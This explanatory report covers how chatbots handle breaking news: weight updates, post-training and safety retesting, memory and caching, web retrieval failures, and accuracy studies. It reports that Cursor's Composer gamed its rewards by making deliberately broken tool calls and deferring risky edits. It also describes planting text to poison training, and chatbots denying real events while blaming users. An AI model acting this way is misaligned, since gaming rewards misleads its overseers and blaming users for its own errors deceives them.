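Building a model from scratch every week would be very expensive, but continued pretraining is much cheaper. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training Llama 3.1 8B on another 6 billion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations. That is 0.04% of the 7.2 × 10²³ used in its original pretraining, and a year of nightly updates of that size would use about 15%. Öncel and colleagues did each run on a single machine with eight chips, and in the two models they tracked, scores stopped improving within the first third of training.

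Frontier models take far more compute to train, but an update need not take a much larger share of it. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, relays a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train. At the same 0.04%, an update would take up to 4 × 10²² operations, about one-eighteenth of what Llama 3.1 8B's pretraining took. A leading developer can afford that, so compute is a weak reason not to update the weights unless the work that follows the update is counted too.

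### Post-training and safety tests

Continued pretraining updates a base model, but users talk to an assistant made by post-training that model. To add news, a developer can update the base model and redo all the post-training, which took well over a week for Olmo 3 Think. The developer can instead train the finished assistant directly on news, but this risks damaging what it learned in post-training.

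Redoing post-training preserves some of the new knowledge. Öncel and colleagues put updated and original versions of OLMo 2 7B through the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and DPO. Before this, the updated base model led the original by nine points on true/false questions from after the cutoff. The lead was five points after SFT (57% correct against 52%) and seven after DPO (59% against 52%).

The researchers also say that Llama 3.1 8B's gains survived SFT, but its scores are mixed. With the main training set and the lower of two learning rates, the updated model's Macro-F1 after SFT was higher than the original model's on after-cutoff multiple choice (0.41 against 0.37) but lower on true/false (0.43 against 0.52). Both models were 53% accurate on the true/false questions, so the updated model was probably giving one of the two answers too often. The higher learning rate gave better scores,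 with 0.47 on both kinds of question. DPO then changed Llama's scores by no more than 0.02.

Training the finished assistant directly is riskier. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) compares several ways of adapting models to new tasks and finds that when behavior drifts, safety, factuality and controllability are often among the properties most affected. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on entirely harmless data weakened a model's safety training. Developers can try to repair such damage with little computation, for example by adding back the weight changes from safety training. But according to *TRACE* (2026), a paper on one such method, these repairs involve a tradeoff between safety and usefulness.

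Either way, someone has to test the result. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, proposes comparing each version with the last on a fixed set of requests:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here g is the type of outcome for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person. If the new version changes the outcome for 30 of 1,000 requests, D is 3%, and a developer needs to inspect those 30. D does not detect cases where the model still answers but now gets the fact wrong, so the developer also has to score the answers for accuracy.

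Tests of a new version can miss rare failures. If the model gives no dangerous answers in 300 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. In a product with a million conversations a day, 1% is 10,000 conversations. Automated tests can run overnight, but experts need longer to check whether they can get the model to help with weapons or hacking. The time needed for this testing is probably the strongest reason against updating a general assistant daily, but it is a much weaker reason against updating it every month or two.

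### False reports and planted text

First reports are often wrong. Suppose an earthquake kills 300 people, but articles from the first evening report 12 deaths. A model trained on those articles that night will give 12 a higher probability, and the corrected articles will then have to outweigh the early ones. The developer could wait a week for more reliable reports, but that would lose much of the benefit of updating quickly.

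A nightly run would also give people a reason to plant text. Someone who wanted a model to repeat a false claim about a company could publish hundreds of pages making it, and the developer would have hours instead of months to filter them out. Manipulation would be even easier if the model learned directly from conversations. Transformer points out that bad actors could easily make a model racist if every piece of user feedback changed its weights.

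Web search is exposed to the same false reports and planted pages, so the main difference is how easily a developer can undo the harm. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an operator can delete a harmful document from a search index, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights. This is somewhat too pessimistic about scheduled updates, because the developer can go back to the previous weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is one way to make this easy, because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In tests by Öncel and colleagues, LoRA with enough added weights learned about as much as full training did. But removing the added weights also removes everything true that they stored. Unreliable text is therefore a fairly good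 reason to wait before training on news, but a poor reason to avoid it altogether.

### One set of weights for everyone

To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes up 64 gigabytes, and a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second needs 16 milliseconds to read them. If fifty users share the same model, the chip can read the weights once and produce a token for each user. If each user had a separately trained copy, the chip would have to read fifty sets of weights. Storing a copy for each of a million users would take 64 petabytes.

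This is a strong argument against full personal copies. LoRA weakens it, because the added weights can be small. Transformer compares the memory needed for one set to the size of a short phone video. But the argument hardly applies to news, which is the same for everyone. A developer could update the shared weights once and copy them to every server, as it does with any new release.

### The dispute over continual learning

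Continual learning after release would go further than a nightly training run, because the model's weights would keep changing in response to the inputs it receives during use. Researchers disagree about how far off this is, whether anyone needs it and whether it would be safe.

Some of the most optimistic forecasts come from Anthropic. Transformer reports that chief executive Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem may be easier than it looks, and that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. By early December 2026, no released general-purpose model fit that prediction. Google researchers had meanwhile published two designs, Titans and Hope, in which parts of the network change during use. Titans adds a small memory module that updates itself when the input is surprising, while the core model stays fixed. Hope has layers that change at different speeds,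 and the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago, told Transformer that this second line of work probably just makes the model forget a little less.

In November 2026, *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) reported that an open model with 27 billion weights had improved by editing them itself, without conventional training. Given access to its weights and its own graded answers, the model identified where it was failing and made edits that raised its accuracy on unseen problems by 6.6 points. Liu presents this as a step toward models that keep upgrading themselves throughout their lives. However, the method depended on graded answers, which are not available for breaking news.

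Others doubt that continual learning will be solved soon. In June 2025, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of it a huge problem and did not expect a solution within a few years. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later agreed. The question was still open in September 2026, when Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked what technical obstacle might keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, answered that it might partly be a failure to solve continual learning, though he thought that scenario unlikely.

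A third group thinks the weights can stay as they are. Nathan Lambert of Ai2 has written that further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that better notes and longer contexts will provide a workable kind of continual learning over 2026 and 2027. This group has the better case for news, because a fact can be added to the context as soon as someone publishes it, and the model can cite the page. If the fact changes, a new page replaces the old one. Updating the weights is more useful for skills, such as the unwritten habits of a programming team, which are hard to put in a note.

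One safety objection to continuous updates is that earlier tests would no longer describe the current model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that learns from its users. Some users push back when it refuses a request, many of them with good reason. If the model learns from user satisfaction, it gradually refuses less, and after six months its safety report is out of date, even though nobody has attacked the model. The computer scientist Yejin Choi also warned at Davos in January 2026 that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid.

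*Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, rejects the idea that a fixed system is the safe choice. As the world changes, either the system's behavior gets worse, as when Llama 3.1 gave an outdated blood-lead threshold, or people have to step in, and both carry risks. But this is an argument for updating models, which a developer can do by releasing tested versions. Letting a model learn unsupervised would be justified only if waiting for the next version did more harm than skipping the tests, and the paper's claim that adaptation is necessary for safety does not settle that. The Oxford group suggests some compromises, such as limiting how far a model may drift before it goes back for testing, but none is mature yet.

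### What developers had shipped by December 2026

No developer is known to have released a general-purpose model that updates its weights through everyday use. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, says so, and in a November 2026 paper Liu still starts from the premise that a language model is trained once and then frozen.

The nearest case is Cursor, which makes programming software. Its Tab model suggests code as the user types. Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the responses for the next training step. The company does something similar with Composer, a model that carries out larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all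 the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. In a live comparison, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

This shows that the loop from use to training to testing can run several times a day for a narrow product, and it gives a real example of the drift that the Oxford group imagined. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer called a software tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid penalties by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the rewards. Failures in programming show up quickly because users reject bad code within the hour, but a false statement about an election may get no such response.

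xAI may have gone some way in the same direction. Aigazine, a small news site, reported a weekly cycle for the Grok 4.20 beta in which the company collected user feedback, trained on it and compared versions before each release. Even if that is accurate, both companies train, test and then release a version with fixed weights. Neither cycle is a way of teaching the model the day's news.

Users may not be able to see when the version changes. Cursor puts new Composer versions behind a setting called Auto, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that providers update models under unchanged names. If a chatbot gets a question wrong on Monday and right on Tuesday, it may be running on different weights, or it may have found a web page that it missed the day before.

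## Why a conversation leaves no trace in the model

When a user corrects one of today's general chatbots and later gets the right answer from it, the model has almost certainly not learned from the correction. A message affects the model's output only while its text is in the context, unless other software has saved that text.

### What happens when a user sends a message

The chat application first assembles the context from the system prompt, the conversation so far and the new message, and turns it into tokens. In each of its layers, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To produce the next token, it computes a third list, the query, at the last position in the text and compares it with the key of each token. Each comparison gives a score s, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

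aⱼ = e^sⱼ / Σᵢ e^sᵢ

In this mechanism, called attention, the share aⱼ determines how strongly token j's value affects the result. If a user mentioned ten messages ago that she is a nurse, a high share for "nurse" lets that word influence the current answer.

When the answer is complete, the application saves its text in the user's chat history, and the server eventually discards the keys and values. The chip has read the weights repeatedly, but no program has calculated a loss or changed a weight.

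For the next message, the process starts again with a longer text. Other companies' software uses Claude through an interface that Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes as stateless, so the software normally sends the full conversation every time. A developer can include an invented answer in that conversation, and Claude will continue from it because it has no record of its earlier answers to check it against.

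OpenAI also describes each request as independent and stateless, although it can store a conversation on its servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend the old text. OpenAI still bills all of that text as input. Anthropic is testing a similar service that deletes a stored conversation within an hour of its last use.

### The temporary cache

Processing the same text again for every message is wasteful. If each message and its answer add 500 tokens, a conversation of twenty messages contains 10,000 tokens, but the model would have to reprocess a total of 95,000 tokens of earlier conversation. Developers avoid most of this work by temporarily storing the keys and values the model computed for earlier text in a key-value cache.

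A request can reuse the cache only if it begins with exactly the same tokens. If one early word changes, the model must recompute everything from that word on. For most of its models since GPT-5.6, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to save an opening and 0.1 times to reuse it. Processing the same opening in ten requests therefore costs 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the normal price of processing it once, instead of 10 times.

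OpenAI keeps these entries for at least 30 minutes by default, or at least 12 hours at a higher price. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists lifetimes of five minutes, renewed with each use, or one hour. The cache saves time and money, but a user can continue a conversation the next day without it because the server can rebuild the keys and values from the saved text.

### Learning in the context and learning in the weights

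A model computes the probability of the next token from two things:

p(next token | context; θ)

Training changes the weights, θ, while a conversation changes only the context. In the Canberra example, a training step raised a weight of 0.5, which would have affected every later user. Suppose instead that a user writes that the capital is Canberra, and this raises the signal from the preceding words from 2 to 6. The weight is still 0.5, but the score rises from 1 to 3 and the probability from 24% to 71%. In the next user's conversation, the signal is 2 again and the probability returns to 24%.

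Researchers use the term "in-context learning" for the effect of the context on a model's responses. A model that has read the rules of an invented card game can apply them at once, which can look just like lasting learning, but it no longer has the rules after the conversation ends.

Some researchers are trying to turn what a model reads into lasting changes in its weights. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights to read a passage and name up to ten of its own layers to update. Software then trained small added weights in those layers on statements derived from the passage. The researchers rewarded the model for answering questions about the new passage accurately and penalized it for forgetting earlier ones. They report that it learned and retained more than models they fine-tuned on one passage after another. So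 far, this is only a laboratory method.

### The minister who resigned this morning

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a minister resigned this morning and names the successor. A minute later, another user asks the same chatbot who the minister is. Both requests may run on the same chip, but the second user's context doesn't contain the first user's message. Unless the product searches the web, the model will probably name the old minister.

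The cache doesn't pass the news to the stranger either. The stranger's request can reuse the first user's keys and values only if it begins with the same text, in which case it already contains the news. At most, the cache can reveal that someone sent a particular text. OpenAI warns developers that a person could submit guesses at another user's prompt and watch for cache hits, and it offers separate cache keys to help prevent this.

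The first user's message can still matter later in four ways.

| Route | Who could benefit | Earliest effect |
|---|---|---|
| The same conversation | The first user | The next answer |
| Saved notes | The first user | Usually the next conversation |
| Feedback button | Possibly everyone, through a later version | Probably weeks or months |
| Use of the chat in training | Possibly everyone, through a later version | Probably months |

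The model can use the news later in the same conversation as long as its text stays in the context. If the conversation grows too long, the application may cut or summarize the oldest part, which may remove the news.

Saved notes could make the news available in the first user's other conversations. But developers design these notes mainly for facts about the user, so the software may not save news of a minister's resignation unless the user asks.

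The feedback button sends the user's complaint to the developer. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, trained teams review feedback together with the related conversation. Reviewers of Gemini chats also suggest better answers, which Google uses to improve later models. Feedback can share more text than the user expects. If a user has turned off the setting that lets Google train on chats and then submits feedback, Google collects up to the last 24 hours of those chats with it. Such feedback may or may not improve a later model's factual knowledge, but it cannot help someone who asks the same question a minute later, since even Cursor's training cycle for its programming model takes about five hours.

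Developers may also train on the chat itself. Google's Keep Activity setting, which allows this, is on by default for adults. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use personal chats and remembered information for training when "Improve the model for everyone" is on. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from business, enterprise or education workspaces. Judging by the gaps between cutoff and release, a model trained on the chat would reach users months later. By then, thousands of news articles will have reported the resignation, so one user's sentence about it will add almost nothing.

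So the stranger depends on the news articles, which the model can find through a web search today or learn from in a training run months from now. The first user's correction contributes very little to either the search or the training.

### How memory features work

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have memory features that carry information from one conversation to the next. These features store text outside the model and later put some of it back into the context. Users can move this text between companies. Google's *Make the switch* tells users to ask their old chatbot for a summary of their preferences and paste it into Gemini. That would be impossible if the memories were in the old chatbot's weights.

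The products differ in when they save notes and what form the notes take. Claude saves them during a conversation, as short files on separate topics, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. If a user mentions that a deadline has moved, the next conversation can use the new date. An older version of Claude's memory, still available to enterprise customers, rewrites a single summary every 24 hours. On paid plans, Claude can also search the text of past chats. ChatGPT's improved memory continually updates a broad summary, while its older version keeps a list of individual items. Gemini uses stored chats to generate what Google calls personalized insights, and separately keeps instructions users ask it to save.

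The software selects which saved information to put back into the context each time. Google says Gemini analyzes the prompt to determine whether saved information or past chats are relevant. OpenAI says ChatGPT looks for such material only when it is likely to improve the answer, and may also use it to write a better web search query. A saved note can therefore have no effect on a particular answer.

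In Gemini, deleting a chat stops the product from using it to personalize answers. In ChatGPT and Claude, a separate note from the chat can remain after the user deletes the chat. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes the product bring up a fact less often but does not delete the source.

### Why "I'll remember that" can be false

A model generates "I'll remember that" because it is a likely reply to a request to remember something. Whether that reply is true depends on the software around the model. The user may have turned memory off or may be in a temporary chat, which ChatGPT doesn't use to create memories. A company that builds an application on a model may not have added a memory feature.

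According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request. It saves information about health, religion or politics only if the user turns on a setting for sensitive topics. Anthropic states that Claude will tell the user when these rules prevent it from saving something.

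Users can check the memory settings for saved information, but this is more reliable in some products than in others. Claude lists everything it has saved by topic. ChatGPT's summary may omit details that the product can still use. Gemini sometimes labels an answer as based on saved information, but Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* warns that this label is occasionally wrong.

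Even when a model correctly says it will remember a correction, the product has only saved a note for one account. The model still gives other users the same answer as before.

### When the old answer wins inside the conversation

A model can fail to use a correction even while the correction is in its context. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied conversations that give a fact and later replace it. They use the term "stale binding" for an answer that gives an old value for the right item, such as "gluten-free" after the user has switched from a gluten-free diet to a Mediterranean one.

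In the simplest test, a text repeatedly assigned new values to one item, and unrelated lines kept the total length constant. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was nearly perfect when there were no replacements and got worse as old values accumulated. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the item. Larger models handled more replacements. With 256 old values, GPT-4o gave an old one on 32 of 36 prompts even after brief reasoning, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model answered all 36 correctly.

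The researchers also wrote 1,200 dialogues about preferences in food, music and learning styles. When a dialogue mentioned the old preference again shortly before the question, Qwen2.5-7B gave the old answer in 76% to 95% of cases. Those figures are probably too high, because a reader might take the late mention as a return to the old preference. When the text clearly marked the mention as history, the rate fell to 26%. In another test with identical messages, moving the historical mention closer to the question raised the rate from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o made no such errors wherever the mention was placed in that test. So it could be risky to tell a small model that the minister has resigned, discuss his record at length and then ask who holds the post.

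The new value was still in the model. Guo and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to identify the current value from 21 candidates. When Qwen answered with an old value, the probe still gave the current one an average probability of 85%. With shuffled labels, the average for the two models they tested was between 3% and 6%. Qwen's errors came from too much attention to the old values. After adjusting for length, the old values' share of the attention given to old and current values was 19 percentage points higher on Qwen's errors than on its correct answers.

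The attention formula shows how this can happen. If the current value has a score of 2 and one old value has a score of 1, the current value gets 73% of the attention the two share. With four old values, each with a score of 1, the current value's share falls to 40%, and with ten it falls to 21%, even though its own score is still 2.

Frontier models often failed a much harder task. Each of 40 logs recorded 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, and the model had to work out what one slot held at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol got 9 right. Claude Opus 4.8 got 18 right and ran out of space on another nine. Both answered all 40 questions correctly when given the final state. The task is closer to bookkeeping than to accepting a correction, so these results are weak evidence that such models would ignore a user who reports one resignation. Four reasoning models chose the best action on 88 to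 95 of 96 prompts about purchasing and scheduling with revised constraints.

The researchers then tried to repair the errors without training the model. A program found the current and old values in each dialogue and shifted the model's attention toward the current one. For comparison, they restated the current value before the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Original | Attention shifted | Current value restated |
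|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 95 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 93 | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 89 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 81 | 98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47 | 92 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38 | 69 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41 | 42 | 99 |

In the first five models, the program adjusted the shift to each dialogue. In the last two, it used a fixed shift, which did almost nothing for the largest model. Restating the fact helped every model, and users can do it too because it requires no access to the model's internals. For saved notes, the results suggest replacing an outdated note instead of adding a contradictory one. But both repairs required the program to identify the current value first. It could do this because the dialogues followed fixed patterns, which real conversations often do not.

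## How chatbots use web search to answer about today's news, and where this fails

A chatbot can report this morning's news if its software finds an article on the web and adds the text to the model's context. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The system decides whether to search, writes a query, chooses pages, reads them and reconciles them with what the model learned in training. Errors at different steps can lead to the same wrong answer.

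In late May 2025, three chatbots named Francis as the current pope, though he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Journalists had asked them for a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reproduces the answers. Gemini cited no pages, so it may not have searched. ChatGPT cited an irrelevant page, the Wikipedia article about the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Copilot called Francis the current pope even though the same answer gave the date of his death.

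### Deciding whether to search

A search uses computing power and delays the answer, so most chatbots don't run one for every question. Software estimates from the question and the conversation whether the model can answer from its weights alone. The companies do not disclose how the software makes this estimate, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University.

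It is difficult to estimate whether an answer has changed because the model's weights contain no information about the event that changed it. Suppose a product searches only if there is at least a 20% chance that the answer has changed since the model's cutoff. Nicolás Maduro had been president of Venezuela since 2013. If that office changes hands about once in 150 months, the chance of a change within 15 months of the cutoff is about 10%, so the product doesn't search. A rule like this works for most questions but fails on surprising events, which are the ones people ask about.

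On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro. *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, published in Wired, describes how the magazine asked four chatbots hours later why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. Gemini answered correctly and cited 15 sources. Claude first replied that this had not happened as of its January 2025 cutoff, then searched, listed ten news sources and summarized the morning's events. ChatGPT denied that there had been an invasion or a capture. *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, quotes ChatGPT blaming the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and social media misinformation, among other things. Perplexity, a service built around web search, also denied the event.

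Wired used a version of ChatGPT with a September 2024 cutoff, and called such errors expected behavior for a model with a cutoff. The Tow Center disagreed. On January 5 it asked ChatGPT the same question, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. Because OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, the Tow Center concluded that the error came from how ChatGPT decides when to search. That is probably right, mainly because Claude and Gemini had found reports of the raid on the same morning. The repeat test is weaker evidence, since OpenAI could have changed its search rules after Wired's article.

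A Perplexity spokesperson gave Wired another explanation, that the system had flagged the question as likely fraud. According to Columbia Journalism Review, this led the model to spend less computation on it. The article calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". This is too generous, because the answer also denied the invasion without giving a date and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. But the article is right that failing to search when asked a plain question about current events is a product defect. Users can't see or control the signals that determine whether the software searches, and the companies advertise live search as the remedy for old training data.

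Gemini blamed the user before ChatGPT and Perplexity did. In the 2025 broadcasters' study, it denied that NASA astronauts had been stuck in space and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. Two astronauts had in fact spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

### Finding and reading the pages

If the product does search, the model has to turn the user's question into a query. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Copilot who had won the legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 results and left out the election held a month before RTP asked. A query without a year could cause this error, because it matches pages about both elections. A query can also repeat a false premise. If a user asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery that Russia in fact shelled, a query with the same wording may mostly find pages that blame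 Ukraine.

Searching in several languages can help. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that a chatbot found the only debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, and summarized it for him (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

A chatbot uses only some of the pages its search returns, and it can pick one that is too old. In 2025, Copilot answered a question about bird flu by reporting that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a BBC article from 2006. A chatbot can also pick a page written to mislead. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Copilot cited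 a site from a network of 13 fake news sites.

Even when the right page is easy to find, a chatbot may cite a different one. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) describes a test in which the Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from ten articles from each of 20 publishers, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Google returned the original within its first three results for every excerpt, yet several of the tools cited copies on other sites or invented links. Unless the software copies the address from the search results, the model generates it token by token, like any other text, and can produce one that doesn't exist.

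The model can then misread the page. Gemini reported that American tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to "fentanyl-related items", while the White House page it cited described the tariffs as punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking. In the broadcasters' study, 12% of the 1,053 answers with direct quotes had significant problems with those quotes. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, also cited by NPR, found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Most of the unsupported claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabrications.

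### When the page and the weights disagree

A chatbot may give an outdated answer even when its search finds a correct, current page. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's return to the presidency as a possibility, though it cited a White House page that showed he was already president. Copilot made a similar error in its answer about the pope.

A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the weights give Francis a score four points higher than Leo's, because twelve years of training text call Francis the pope. A page about the new pope adds three points to Leo's score. Francis still leads by one point, and softmax gives him 73%. If a second page adds another three points, Leo leads by two and gets 88%. (Real models do not simply add up points for each page, and several copies of one report should not count as separate evidence.)

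The opposite error occurs when an old page overrides newer knowledge in the weights. If the weights favor the right answer by one point of log-odds and an outdated page adds three points to the old answer, the model gives the old answer a probability of 88%.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, found this effect while studying something else. They wanted to know how many answers in five popular sets of test questions had gone out of date. Their software looked up the current answer to each time-sensitive question in July 2025, and the official answer differed from it in 24% to 64% of cases, depending on the set. They then tested eight models and computed

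gap = share of answers matching current facts − share matching the official answers

A positive gap means that a model is more up to date than the test. One of the sets, BoolQ from 2019, comes with a passage for each question. Without the passages, the gap for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was +2.7 percentage points, so its own knowledge was slightly more current than the test. With them, the gap fell to −12.2 because the old passages led the model to give outdated answers more often.

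The exact numbers are doubtful. The 64% figure for BoolQ, whose questions have yes-or-no answers, is hard to believe for six years of change. Jiang and colleagues also checked some of the looked-up answers by hand and found that about one in ten did not match the evidence. But the same flaws affect the results with and without the passages, so the direction of the difference between them is more reliable than its size. The study covered only small models, apart from GPT-4o-mini.

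It would be better to train a model to compare a page's date with the end of its training text than to always trust the page or always trust its weights. A model with training text up to 2025 should discount an article from 2006 and accept one from this morning. This requires pages with reliable dates and a model that can estimate roughly where its own knowledge ends, which models often can't do. Users can get some of the benefit by asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources a second time, which Caulfield told NPR usually produces a better answer.

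### How often chatbots get the news wrong

In one of the largest tests, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorializing and the separation of fact from opinion. They found that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was the most common, with significant problems in 31% of answers, and 20% had significant problems with accuracy.

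Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, against 30% to 37% for the other three products. Almost all of the difference came from sourcing. All four had significant accuracy problems in 18% to 22% of their answers. Excluding sourcing problems, the error rate depended heavily on the question. Journalists found significant problems in 47% of the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which had changed repeatedly, but in only 9% of those about how many countries were hosting the 2026 World Cup.

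The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. On its own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two tests, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then, 10% of people in the Reuters Institute's annual survey used chatbots for news.

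In a newer test, the evaluation company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also reported that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but that figure combines factual errors with judgments about fairness.

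In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began asking Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about claims just before it published fact checks of them, and again afterwards. Its reporters recorded 39 major errors in five months but did not say how many answers they had checked, so the error rate is unknown. The list of errors has 33 entries from before the fact checks were published, and 27 of those concern pictures or videos. For example, several models accepted an AI-generated image of a damaged Ryanair cabin window as real.

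Chatbots often did better once a fact check had been published. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture corrected itself, but two Gemini models continued to accept a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission. Grok at first made up a quote from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. After the fact check it dropped the quote, but then denied that he was mayor. Mamdani took office in January 2026, more than a year after Grok-4's stated cutoff, so Grok may have dropped the quote because of a page it found but relied on its weights when it denied he was mayor.

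The chatbots did much better in the test by NPR and NewsGuard. The researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. In July 2026 they put these 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and four search engines. The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots failed to challenge the story at all in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. For search engines, the relevant first-page links offered only false information in 18 of 120 cases, or 15%. One of the four engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have raised that figure.

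The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of them.

| Test | Period | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | May–June 2025 | 2,709 answers, four chatbots | 20% had significant accuracy problems |
| Forum AI, reported by News Times | Published May 2026 | Over 3,100 questions, four chatbots | Nearly 36% of election answers had a factual error |
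| Full Fact | Five months from February 2026 | Claims under fact check, five models | 39 major errors |
| NPR | July 2026 | 180 answers, six chatbots | About 25% did not clearly debunk the story, including 7% with no challenge at all |

### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from what each test counts as a failure. The broadcasters' 45% includes answers that were true but badly sourced. Their questions also asked each chatbot to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which gave it more chances to misattribute something. NPR graded only the central claim. The broadcasters' 20% for accuracy is a fairer comparison with NPR's 25%, and those two figures are close. All of NPR's questions were about false stories, and half of them assumed that the story was true, while the broadcasters used ordinary questions from their audiences. Similar rates on harder questions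 may mean that chatbots improved between the two tests. (The broadcasters also have a commercial interest in the subject, but an error such as naming the wrong pope doesn't depend on who grades it.)

Timing probably explains much of the gap between NPR's and Full Fact's results. Some of the false stories NPR tested were months old, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked each one. Full Fact asked its first round of questions before its own article existed. Abu-Fadel reports that Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers found that models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76% of the others. Fact-checkers tend to choose claims that are already getting attention, so other good coverage of those claims may account for some of the difference.

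The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that models did poorly at fact-checking from their weights alone. Web search helped unevenly, and evidence selected by people also helped. A chatbot with search is therefore least reliable in the first hours after an event, when there are few good pages to find.

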